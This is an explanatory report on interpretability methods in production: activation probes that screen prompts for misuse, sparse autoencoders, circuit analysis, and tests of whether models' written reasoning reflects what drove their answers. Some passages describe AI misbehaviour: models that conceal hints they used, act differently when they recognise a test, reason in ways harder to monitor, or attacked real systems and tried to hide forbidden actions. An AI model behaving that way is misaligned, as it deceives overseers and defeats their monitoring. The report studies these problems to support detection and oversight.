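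The probe and the language model work together through two thresholds. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.9. The system lets through a prompt with a probe score of 0.02 and flags one with a score of 0.97. It sends a prompt with a score of 0.4 to a language model, which follows written instructions to decide whether the request is harmful. The average cost per prompt is

cost = cost of the probe + share of prompts passed on × cost of the language model

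With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, this arrangement had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, that would mean sending about 2% of prompts to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues also report a setting that sends 8%.

Adding even a weaker classifier can reduce the error. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same effect in their own two-stage tests, and suggest it happens because the two classifiers make different mistakes. The probe can clear some harmless prompts that the language model would have flagged.

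Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars of most settings overlap, so the two-stage system's error may be no lower than Flash's. This hardly matters for a company choosing between them, because the saving is so large.

"Error" here is also a weighted average that reflects Google's priorities. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 10 times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. Attacks are rare, so a probe with even a low false alarm rate would flag many more innocent users than attackers. A company with other priorities would choose different weights and might prefer a different probe.

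### Why ordinary probes failed on long inputs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the standard probe did badly on very long ones. The probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a short passage has less influence in a longer prompt.

Suppose the personal-data filter gives each of the four tokens in a phone number a score of +3 before the σ function, and every other token −1. In an eight-token message, the average is +1, which gives a probability of 0.73. In a 1,000-token document with the same phone number, the average is −0.98 and the probability is 0.27.

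Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, because the phone number scores 0.95 in either text. But then a single odd token can trigger a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would trigger one.

Both problems appear in the results of Kramár and colleagues:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
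|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no probe | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

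An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. It did not work well enough on long prompts unless its training data included them, which made training 22 times as expensive. The sliding-window version calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This makes a single token less likely to cause an alarm, while a short passage can still affect the result in a long text. The sliding-window version was trained only on short prompts, but its error came close to that of the attention probe trained on long ones.

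Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced a probe with an error of 2.53%. The differences among the best designs were not statistically significant.

The paper's text ranks one sliding-window probe ahead of all the language models, but its detailed results give that probe an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, the probes seem roughly as accurate as the language models and cost a tiny fraction as much to run. These figures come from prepared test sets, some built from users' prompts with personal details removed, and don't measure how the deployed system performs. Kramár and colleagues stress that neither probes nor language models reliably stop people who keep adapting their attacks.

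### Anthropic, OpenAI and Rakuten

Anthropic also turned to probes to reduce computation. An earlier safeguard, which used separate classifiers to check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models, increased computation by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. They gave 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the probe's extra computation, because the real figure would reveal details of the model. Like Google, they had trouble with averages, so they used the highest moving average instead.

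Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first probe because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In Google's system, by contrast, a high enough probe score decides the outcome on its own.

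Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That rate comes from live use, unlike Google's published figures, though Anthropic is reporting on its own product. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time.

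*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the system, describes a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 that uses activations from all layers. The probe learned to imitate a large classifier that takes more compute to run, by training on that classifier's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. A quarter of the available examples was enough to train it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a language-model reviewer.

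The case closest to the personal-data example comes from outside the AI laboratories. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by staff of Rakuten and the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a filter for English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The filter sorts each token into one of five classes: name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. To protect customers, the team trained it only on invented messages, then tested it on real ones.

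Rakuten's filter probes the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one answering the customer. Running a second model takes extra compute, but a company can do this even if its main model is available only through an API. The deployed probe uses features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations because this version performed better when the messages changed from synthetic to real.

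Goodfire reports that the probe performed about as well as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 when they were prompted for the same task, but cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. When the team prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find personal data, its F1 score was 51%, against 96% for a probe on the same model.

That comparison favours the probe, since the probe had labelled training data and the prompted model did not. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the team trained further on the same task. It found as many pieces of personal data as the probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. Goodfire accepts that a company with a single task may be better off with such a model. The argument for probes is that once the second model is running, a company can add more probes at almost no cost and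 without affecting the existing ones.

### Detection without explanation

If a student asks Gemini how a famous data breach happened and the probe flags the question by mistake, the system has only a score, perhaps 0.93, and a threshold. It cannot give the student a reason, and the probe's weights would not help, because they are a long list of unlabelled numbers. The same would be true of a probe that an insurer used to send letters about empty homes to a specialist. The score might be accurate and useful, but the policyholder could not learn from it why the model rejected the claim.

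Whether such probes count as adopted explainability depends on the definition. Calderon and Reichart define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of the system. An explanation must also communicate those insights to stakeholders in terms they understand. Hewitt and Liang's probes meet the first definition because they were used to find out what ELMo encodes. Google's probes meet it only loosely, because they extract information about the user's prompt and use the activations as a convenient input for a classifier. None of the deployed probes meets the second definition for users.

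Rakuten's filter comes closest to offering an explanation, because people can give readable labels to the features it uses. An engineer could check whether the probe relies on something sensible, such as a feature for street names, or on a quirk of the synthetic training messages. Goodfire describes its first look at these features as encouraging, but leaves using them for checking and debugging to future work. Rakuten adopted the probe for its accuracy and cost.

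A company can also measure these things before it commits to a method. An engineer can count a detector's misses by comparing its alarms with labels, and can read the savings from the computing bill. No such labels exist for the true reasons behind a rejected claim. This probably helps explain why probes reached production as detectors, while their original use, studying what a model encodes, stayed in research.

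Anthropic has a second misuse check that, unlike a probe, gives a written reason. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in use since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Like a probe, it takes little extra compute because the system has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, with a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. Each assessment contains a priority score and one sentence on what led to it. If that sentence is true, a human reviewer can act on it more easily than on a score of 0.93 alone.

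## Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis

A probe can only detect a property that somebody chose in advance. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the properties a model represents without naming them first, and they use circuit analysis to work out how the model uses those properties. Much of the recent conference literature is about these two methods. In most direct comparisons, though, SAEs have done worse than simpler tools, including probes, and only a few organisations are known to use SAEs in their daily work.

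### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation value rarely stands for a single concept. Language models represent many more concepts than they have values per token, so one value might rise for legal phrases, French text and days of the week. SAEs rest on the assumptions that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and that any one token involves only a few concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) acknowledges that some researchers dispute the first assumption.

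An SAE turns an activation x into a longer list z of feature values, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The tables W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are what the SAE learns, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the following loss over a large number of tokens:

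L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most feature values to zero, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose an activation has only two values, and an SAE has three features: "vacant buildings" with direction (1, 0), "water damage" with direction (0, 1), and "burst pipes in vacant buildings" with direction (0.6, 0.8). A token in the policyholder's letter has the activation (1.2, 1.6). The SAE could rebuild it exactly from the first two features, with values 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a value of 2. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for using the first two features and 0.20 for using only the third, so training favours using only the third.

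The "vacant buildings" feature then stays at zero, although the letter is about a vacant building. An auditor who searched for letters that activate this feature would miss this letter. Researchers call this problem feature absorption. It arises from the penalty and may be unrelated to how the model itself organises the two ideas.

Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature values for each token. The number of active features per token varies widely between SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which 10 or 11 were active for an average token. In one SAE in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 1,290 of roughly 64,000 were active, too many for a person to read through for each word.

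The features have no names at first, and there are too many to label by hand. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes the usual solution. A language model compares texts where a feature has a high value with texts where it has a low value, and proposes a concept that only the first group shares. A language model then marks further texts for that concept, and researchers check how well the marks agree with the feature's values. One feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" responded to texts in English, French and Spanish. Another, from an SAE trained on US congressional speeches, responded to people named Katie or Kathryn.

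### Tracing a circuit

Like a probe, an SAE shows what information an activation contains, but the model may not use that information. Circuit analysis therefore applies causal tests, similar to those used for probes, to one component after another.

The insurer's engineer could prepare two letters that differ in one word, so that the flat is "empty" in one and "occupied" in the other. Suppose the model gives them rejection probabilities of 0.91 and 0.30. The engineer saves the activations from the first letter, runs the model on the second, and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. The effect of that activation is

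effect = (probability after the swap − 0.30) / (0.91 − 0.30)

If the probability rises to 0.85, the effect is 0.90, and the swap has restored most of the difference between the letters. Repeating the test for each activation shows where the model carries the information that matters. This procedure, called activation patching, can take a lot of computation. For a 500-token letter and a 32-layer model, swapping each token's activation at each layer takes 16,000 runs. Single swaps can also miss components that matter, because if two components do the same job, replacing only one may change nothing.

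An engineer can similarly change a single SAE feature f from its current value z_f to a chosen value α by adding (α − z_f) times the feature's direction to the activation, then letting the model continue. Setting α to zero removes the feature, and a large α forces it on, which is a form of steering.

A study by Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers in 2025 used both ideas to find out how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Peng and colleagues count it among the successes of SAEs, although strictly it used transcoders, close relatives that predict a later layer's values instead of rebuilding the same layer. The analysis went roughly as follows:

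1. The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".
2. The researchers looked at the features active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. One of them stood for "rabbit".
3. They traced connections between features. Features for the rhyme sound fed into the "rabbit" feature, which in turn influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.
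4. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they forced on a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

The last step makes the explanation convincing because changing the rhyme that the model had evidently selected in advance changed the whole line. An engineer could have trained a probe to detect planned rhymes, but only after suspecting that the model planned them.

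Attribution graphs map the connections between features, and their reliability is disputed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) questions their reliability using SAEs for models of 70 and 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

### AxBench: simple methods against SAEs

The poem shows that editing a feature can work. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works in general. They took 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features and assembled 144 training examples for each, half of them containing the concept. They then compared methods on two tasks, at two layers in each of two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

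In the detection task, a method had to identify whether a text contained a given concept. The score was the probability that a text with the concept ranked above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the steering task, a method had to make the model include the concept in its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

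| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means, one of the simplest methods, averages a model's activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It did better than SAEs at both tasks, although SAEs take far more data and computation to train.

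SAE steering scored 0.165 on average. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, at least 83% of the replies scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. Linear probes steered even worse, so an engineer who has a good detector should not expect to control the model with it.

The detection results suggest that the labels were a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often had a suitable feature, but the concept's label was attached to a different one. They acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. A method that counts words scored 0.914, so much of this test did not require access to the model's activations.

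Jørgensen and Hansen labeled SAE features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each feature. They describe AxBench as having used one strength throughout, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the improvement probably came mainly from better labels and from selecting features. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find it among the best 50. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

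### SAE features against ordinary probes

An engineer can train a probe on SAE features instead of raw activations. Researchers had good reason to expect this to help, since a probe that uses a few meaningful features might need less data and be less easily misled by coincidences in the training data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or a name belonged to a basketball player. It measured whether a practitioner who keeps whichever method does best on validation data would get better results on new data by adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods.

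With plenty of clean data, the imagined practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried harder conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or mislabelled some examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression generalised better overall.

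The readable features helped to show why. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features had a label about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe's score on the altered texts by 0.024, a small but real benefit of having labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws in the data.

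The results of such tests depend heavily on the baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had published a few months earlier. It also warns that an SAE with a lower reconstruction error may be no more useful.

One likely reason for the poor results is that an SAE loses information. Peng and colleagues point out that the rebuilt activation can only contain less information than the original. The sparsity penalty makes an SAE readable but removes more information, which seems to make the SAE a worse detector. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with more active features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a new design, which did best on one set of probing tasks with 320 active features, the highest number tested.

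Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw activations worked better than SAE features on average across many tasks. Rakuten's personal-data filter is an exception, since SAE features worked better on real messages. An engineer with both options could test them.

### Google DeepMind puts less work into SAEs

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the SAEs that most of these studies used, reported their own test in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and requests that looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

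Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples, and although about 20 features could, they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on SAE reconstructions of the activations, which is direct evidence that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

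SAEs helped Smith and colleagues clean the data by revealing irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned them. The team thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

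The team then decided to do less SAE research. Smith and colleagues did not think their own experiment alone justified this, but several other groups, including the one behind AxBench, had also reported negative results. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They thought the field was probably putting too much effort into SAEs, but they expected SAEs to remain useful for debugging and did not rule out returning to SAE research.

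### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues reply that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong task. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers named a concept and tested how well each method could detect it or add it. Prompts and probes do this well, but they are much less useful to somebody who doesn't know which concept matters. Peng and colleagues cite work that used SAEs to look for concepts that predict whether readers click on a headline, or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to.

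If an auditor at the insurer suspects that the model penalises spelling mistakes, a probe or a few altered letters are enough to test this. If the auditor only knows that some groups of claimants fare worse than expected, an SAE could list features that are more active in rejected letters, and "spelling mistakes" might be among them.

The distinction is sound, but baselines are still needed. An auditor could also give a language model accepted and rejected letters and ask how they differ. Evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues on flawed datasets suggests that simple methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries.

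The auditor's list of features may also be incomplete or partly accidental. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs can behave alike without learning the same features, so a second SAE might give the auditor a different list. In one comparison, an SAE trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.797 on a probing test, against 0.805 for one trained on all of it.

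This is less of a problem for discovery than for explanation. The auditor can check each candidate by correcting the spelling in a sample of letters and running the model again. A false lead wastes some time, but a true one is useful even if the SAE missed others. If the insurer instead sent a policyholder the list of active features as the reason for a rejection, nobody would have tested whether those features affected the decision.

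Others defend the research as science. A biologist can study how a cell works without promising a treatment, and the couplet experiment taught researchers something about language models whether or not it has a practical use. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who criticise explainability research for neglecting its users, exempt work on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. But the exemption may not cover many papers. By their count, 76% of explainability papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical benefit, and when a paper promises one, readers can reasonably ask for evidence.

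### The debate in late 2026

The two best-known industrial teams have both moved away from trying to understand a model completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how the DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to specific safety problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

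Both teams still study the internals of models, and Anthropic still develops SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool and present a version that works on whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. Anthropic researchers have also developed alternatives. Their Jacobian lens translates activations into readable concepts using a single linear map for each layer, which they produce by averaging gradients over many token positions. In the October edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve on the lens by sorting activations into clusters and discarding the clusters that give poor results. They also borrow layer-wise relevance propagation from the saliency literature, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

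Other researchers are still trying to fix SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) attributes some of their faults to a handful of activation values that are far larger than the rest, and tests a modified design. More broadly, a 26,000-word essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. The essay drew both praise and scepticism, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America (2026).

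Sparse autoencoders are now one tool among several, and few people on the teams that invested most in them still defend the strongest claims about them. The case for reading activations in some form has become stronger, because models' written reasoning has become less informative.

### Routine use and demonstrations

That last concern appears in recent safety assessments. AI developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour, at or before its release. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who reads only what such a model writes may miss an important step in its reasoning. These findings are reasons to examine activations,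 but they do not show that SAEs or circuits can reveal what the written reasoning leaves out.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model had represented internally when it acted, and which parts of the context had influenced it. Their question is similar to the policyholder's, since both concern why a model produced one particular output. Anthropic does this work repeatedly, rather than as a demonstration, but it requires specialists with full access to the model, who can spend far more time on one incident than an insurer could spend on one letter.

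Even in this setting, a simple method may be the useful one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses research on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Nanda says that taking the difference in activations between two prompts and subtracting it from the model's activations worked, while ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing. This is the difference-in-means method from AxBench, with one example on each side.

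Outside the AI developers, the clearest routine use of SAE features is Rakuten's filter, which uses them for detection, not explanation. Goodfire, Rakuten's partner on the filter, became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026, which means it examines OpenAI's models from within the company. The appointment shows demand for interpretability specialists but is little evidence of which of their methods are useful.

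Barclays is the most interesting case in finance, though it appears to be at an earlier stage. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, October 2026) describes a system that reads the internal states of AI agents and flags those about to do something risky. Its developers, Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, discussed the method on a Risk.net podcast a few days later. Shater, a managing director who heads the bank's AI and machine-learning work in risk, is in a position to put the method to use, but Mannix calls it a "research setup", and there is no public evidence that it monitors live agents.

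The two had already published a technical paper, *Beyond the black box* (2026), in September. An earlier paper with the same title, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), describes applications to credit risk, bias and hallucinations. It uses SAEs, activation patching and logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds directly to the score of an output token. It presents these methods as a departure from normal practice in finance, where interpretability has traditionally relied on SHAP, feature importance and rules.

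*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) is a demonstration that applies DeepMind's public SAEs to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for finance research. According to the paper, one attraction for other users is that they can study such a model without retraining it. However, this requires SAEs already trained for the model they use, and a bank that relies on a closed model has neither the SAEs nor the activations to train them on.

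### Influence through other research

Research can affect practice even if no one outside a laboratory uses its methods. For example, a developer might read a paper about how models store facts and then design a better model. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of influence within language-processing research. It built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them. It also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners in 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability and analysis.

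By these measures, the subfield of interpretability and analysis was influential. A random paper from the subfield in 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random one on machine translation. Most of the citations came from outside the subfield. Of the respondents who worked outside it, 60% said it gave them research ideas, and only 6.5% of all respondents said it had no effect on their work.

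Mosbach and colleagues read a sample of papers closely and found many new methods that grew out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Respondents considered it least relevant to the engineering of large language models, and 31% said it was unimportant there. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, possibly because they know its limits better or have read more of its weaker papers.

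These results cover research up to 2023, and "interpretability and analysis" includes much more than work on model internals. The first papers applying SAEs to language models appeared only that year, so the study provides almost no evidence about them. It also measured influence on other researchers, and insurers may never use an idea that spreads through conference papers.

The DeepMind experiment suggests one indirect route from SAE research to practice. Smith and colleagues used linear probes as a baseline for testing SAEs, and the probes were so accurate and needed so little compute that the team recommended them for monitoring. János Kramár, one of the researchers, was later the first author of the paper that informed Gemini's production probes.

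## The model's own explanations, citations and run logs

Companies with API-only access cannot use sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis, and SHAP and LIME work better for classifiers than for generated text. Word scores can be of limited use even when the weights are available. *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist* (Nelen, 2024), a thesis project at the publisher Elsevier, describes a tool that showed data scientists word scores, the model's uncertainty and contrastive explanations. The tool helped them understand the model but did not give them enough insight to make it more accurate.

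Many users of large generative models rely on the model's stated reasons, the documents it cites, and a record of what the system did. Papers on written explanations made up 48.7% of the LLM papers that Calderon and Reichart counted outside language-processing research. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents had used or studied LLM-based explanations.

### Asking the model for its reasons

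Suppose the insurer's chat model has rejected the claim for the burst pipe, and the claims handler wants to know why. The handler can ask afterwards:

1. The software sends the model the letter, the policy, the decision "reject" and the question "Why?"
2. The model generates text that is likely to follow, such as "The flat stood empty for more than 60 days."

The model has learned from human writing which reasons usually accompany a rejection, so it could write this sentence regardless of what produced the decision. An engineer can test this by changing "reject" to "accept" in the first step. If the model then produces an equally fluent justification for acceptance, its reasons show little more than its ability to justify a given outcome.

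The handler could also have asked for a chain of thought, in which the model writes its reasoning before its decision. If x is the letter and policy, c the chain of thought and y the decision, the model generates c from x, and then generates y with probability p(y | x, c). Both x and c are inputs to the decision, so either can influence it. The model might reject the claim because of the spelling mistakes in the letter, even if c contains nothing about spelling.

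A chain of thought can therefore be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the answer or by including steps that didn't affect it.

Either kind of written reason can still be useful as a justification. The handler can look up the 60-day rule and check the dates in the letter. If both are right, the rejection is defensible under the policy, even if the model reached it without using the rule.

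### Hints that models use but do not mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023) was an early test of whether models' explanations omit factors that influenced their answers. In one experiment, the prompt contained multiple-choice examples with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. Across several such manipulations, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

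In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice exam question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]".
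3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its rate of mentioning the hint is 25%. A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, so researchers also need to check that it switches to the hinted option more often than to the others.

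*Reasoning for No Reason*, an account of the study, reports that the hints took six forms and all pointed to wrong answers. Anthropic, in its own description, says some pointed to correct answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and R1 in 39%. The Decoder reports that these rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, and that they were also lower on harder questions. A hint is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one, so the model could use it without writing anything down. The lower rates on harder questions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that written reasoning becomes more reliable as tasks get harder.

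### Newer measurements

More recent studies report higher rates, though on different models. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that training method predicted these rates better than model size did.

A large test produces too many chains of thought for people to read, so a classifier has to label whether each one acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, the overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7% with one classifier and 82.6% with another, a large difference for anyone deciding whether to rely on the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about this problem. The rise from Anthropic's 25% to about 70% or 80% does not establish progress, because both the models and the scoring method changed.

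How often a single model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* cites a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Anthropic had measured 39% for the same model. An engineer at the insurer could not use any of these figures to estimate how often a chain of thought leaves out the spelling mistakes.

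Hint tests may also be becoming less useful. Anthropic has written in later system cards that they no longer work on its newer models because these models have stopped using the hints, although other researchers have disputed this. If a model ignores every hint, the test cannot show whether its chain of thought would mention a hint that it did use. The model may also still be influenced by information the test doesn't cover, such as a policyholder's postcode, even if it ignores hints such as a professor's opinion.

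### Written steps that make no difference

Researchers test whether the steps in a chain of thought matter by changing them. *Lie to Me* describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the chain short, adding mistakes to it, or paraphrasing it. If removing half the chain doesn't change the answer, that half was probably unnecessary. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader would not notice.

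For the insurance claim, the model might write that the flat had been empty since 1 December, that the pipe burst 104 days later on 15 March, and that the limit is 60 days. The engineer changes "104" to "14" and lets the model continue. If the decision changes to "accept", the written number of days affected it. If the decision stays "reject", the model may not have used the written calculation, or it may have used the correct number without writing it down, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one.

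*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tests whether the answer needs the reasoning steps (necessity) and whether the steps are enough to produce it (sufficiency). The method needs only API access, so a company could apply it to a closed commercial model. The paper also cites several related results from 2026. In one experiment, the steps stopped influencing the answer after 70% to 85% of the chain, which suggests the model had settled on its answer by then. In another, models decided on an answer before they generated any reasoning.

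A third result is that rewarding reasoning models only for correct final answers, a common training method, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. A company that picks its model by accuracy would not notice the drop.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not an explanation. The tests above support this view well. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it omits an influence or includes a step that didn't affect the answer, and the text is fluent enough that few readers would think to check. Calderon and Reichart describe written reasons as the "de facto method" for explaining LLM outputs, even though such reasons have a reputation for being unfaithful.

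Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in an August 2025 post that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are unfaithful. Their argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. A model can follow the professor's hint in a single step, so the hint need not appear in the text. If the hint were a long calculation that led to the answer, the model would probably have to write out the calculation to use it, and a reader would see it. Anthropic's researchers similarly limited their conclusion to tasks that do not require written reasoning.

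The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree more about what the text is for. A safety team that monitors thousands of runs for dangerous plans can benefit from chains of thought that reveal most of those plans, although Anthropic warned that monitoring is unlikely to catch rare and catastrophic behaviour reliably. The policyholder is contesting only one decision, and a text that is usually right may be wrong about that one.

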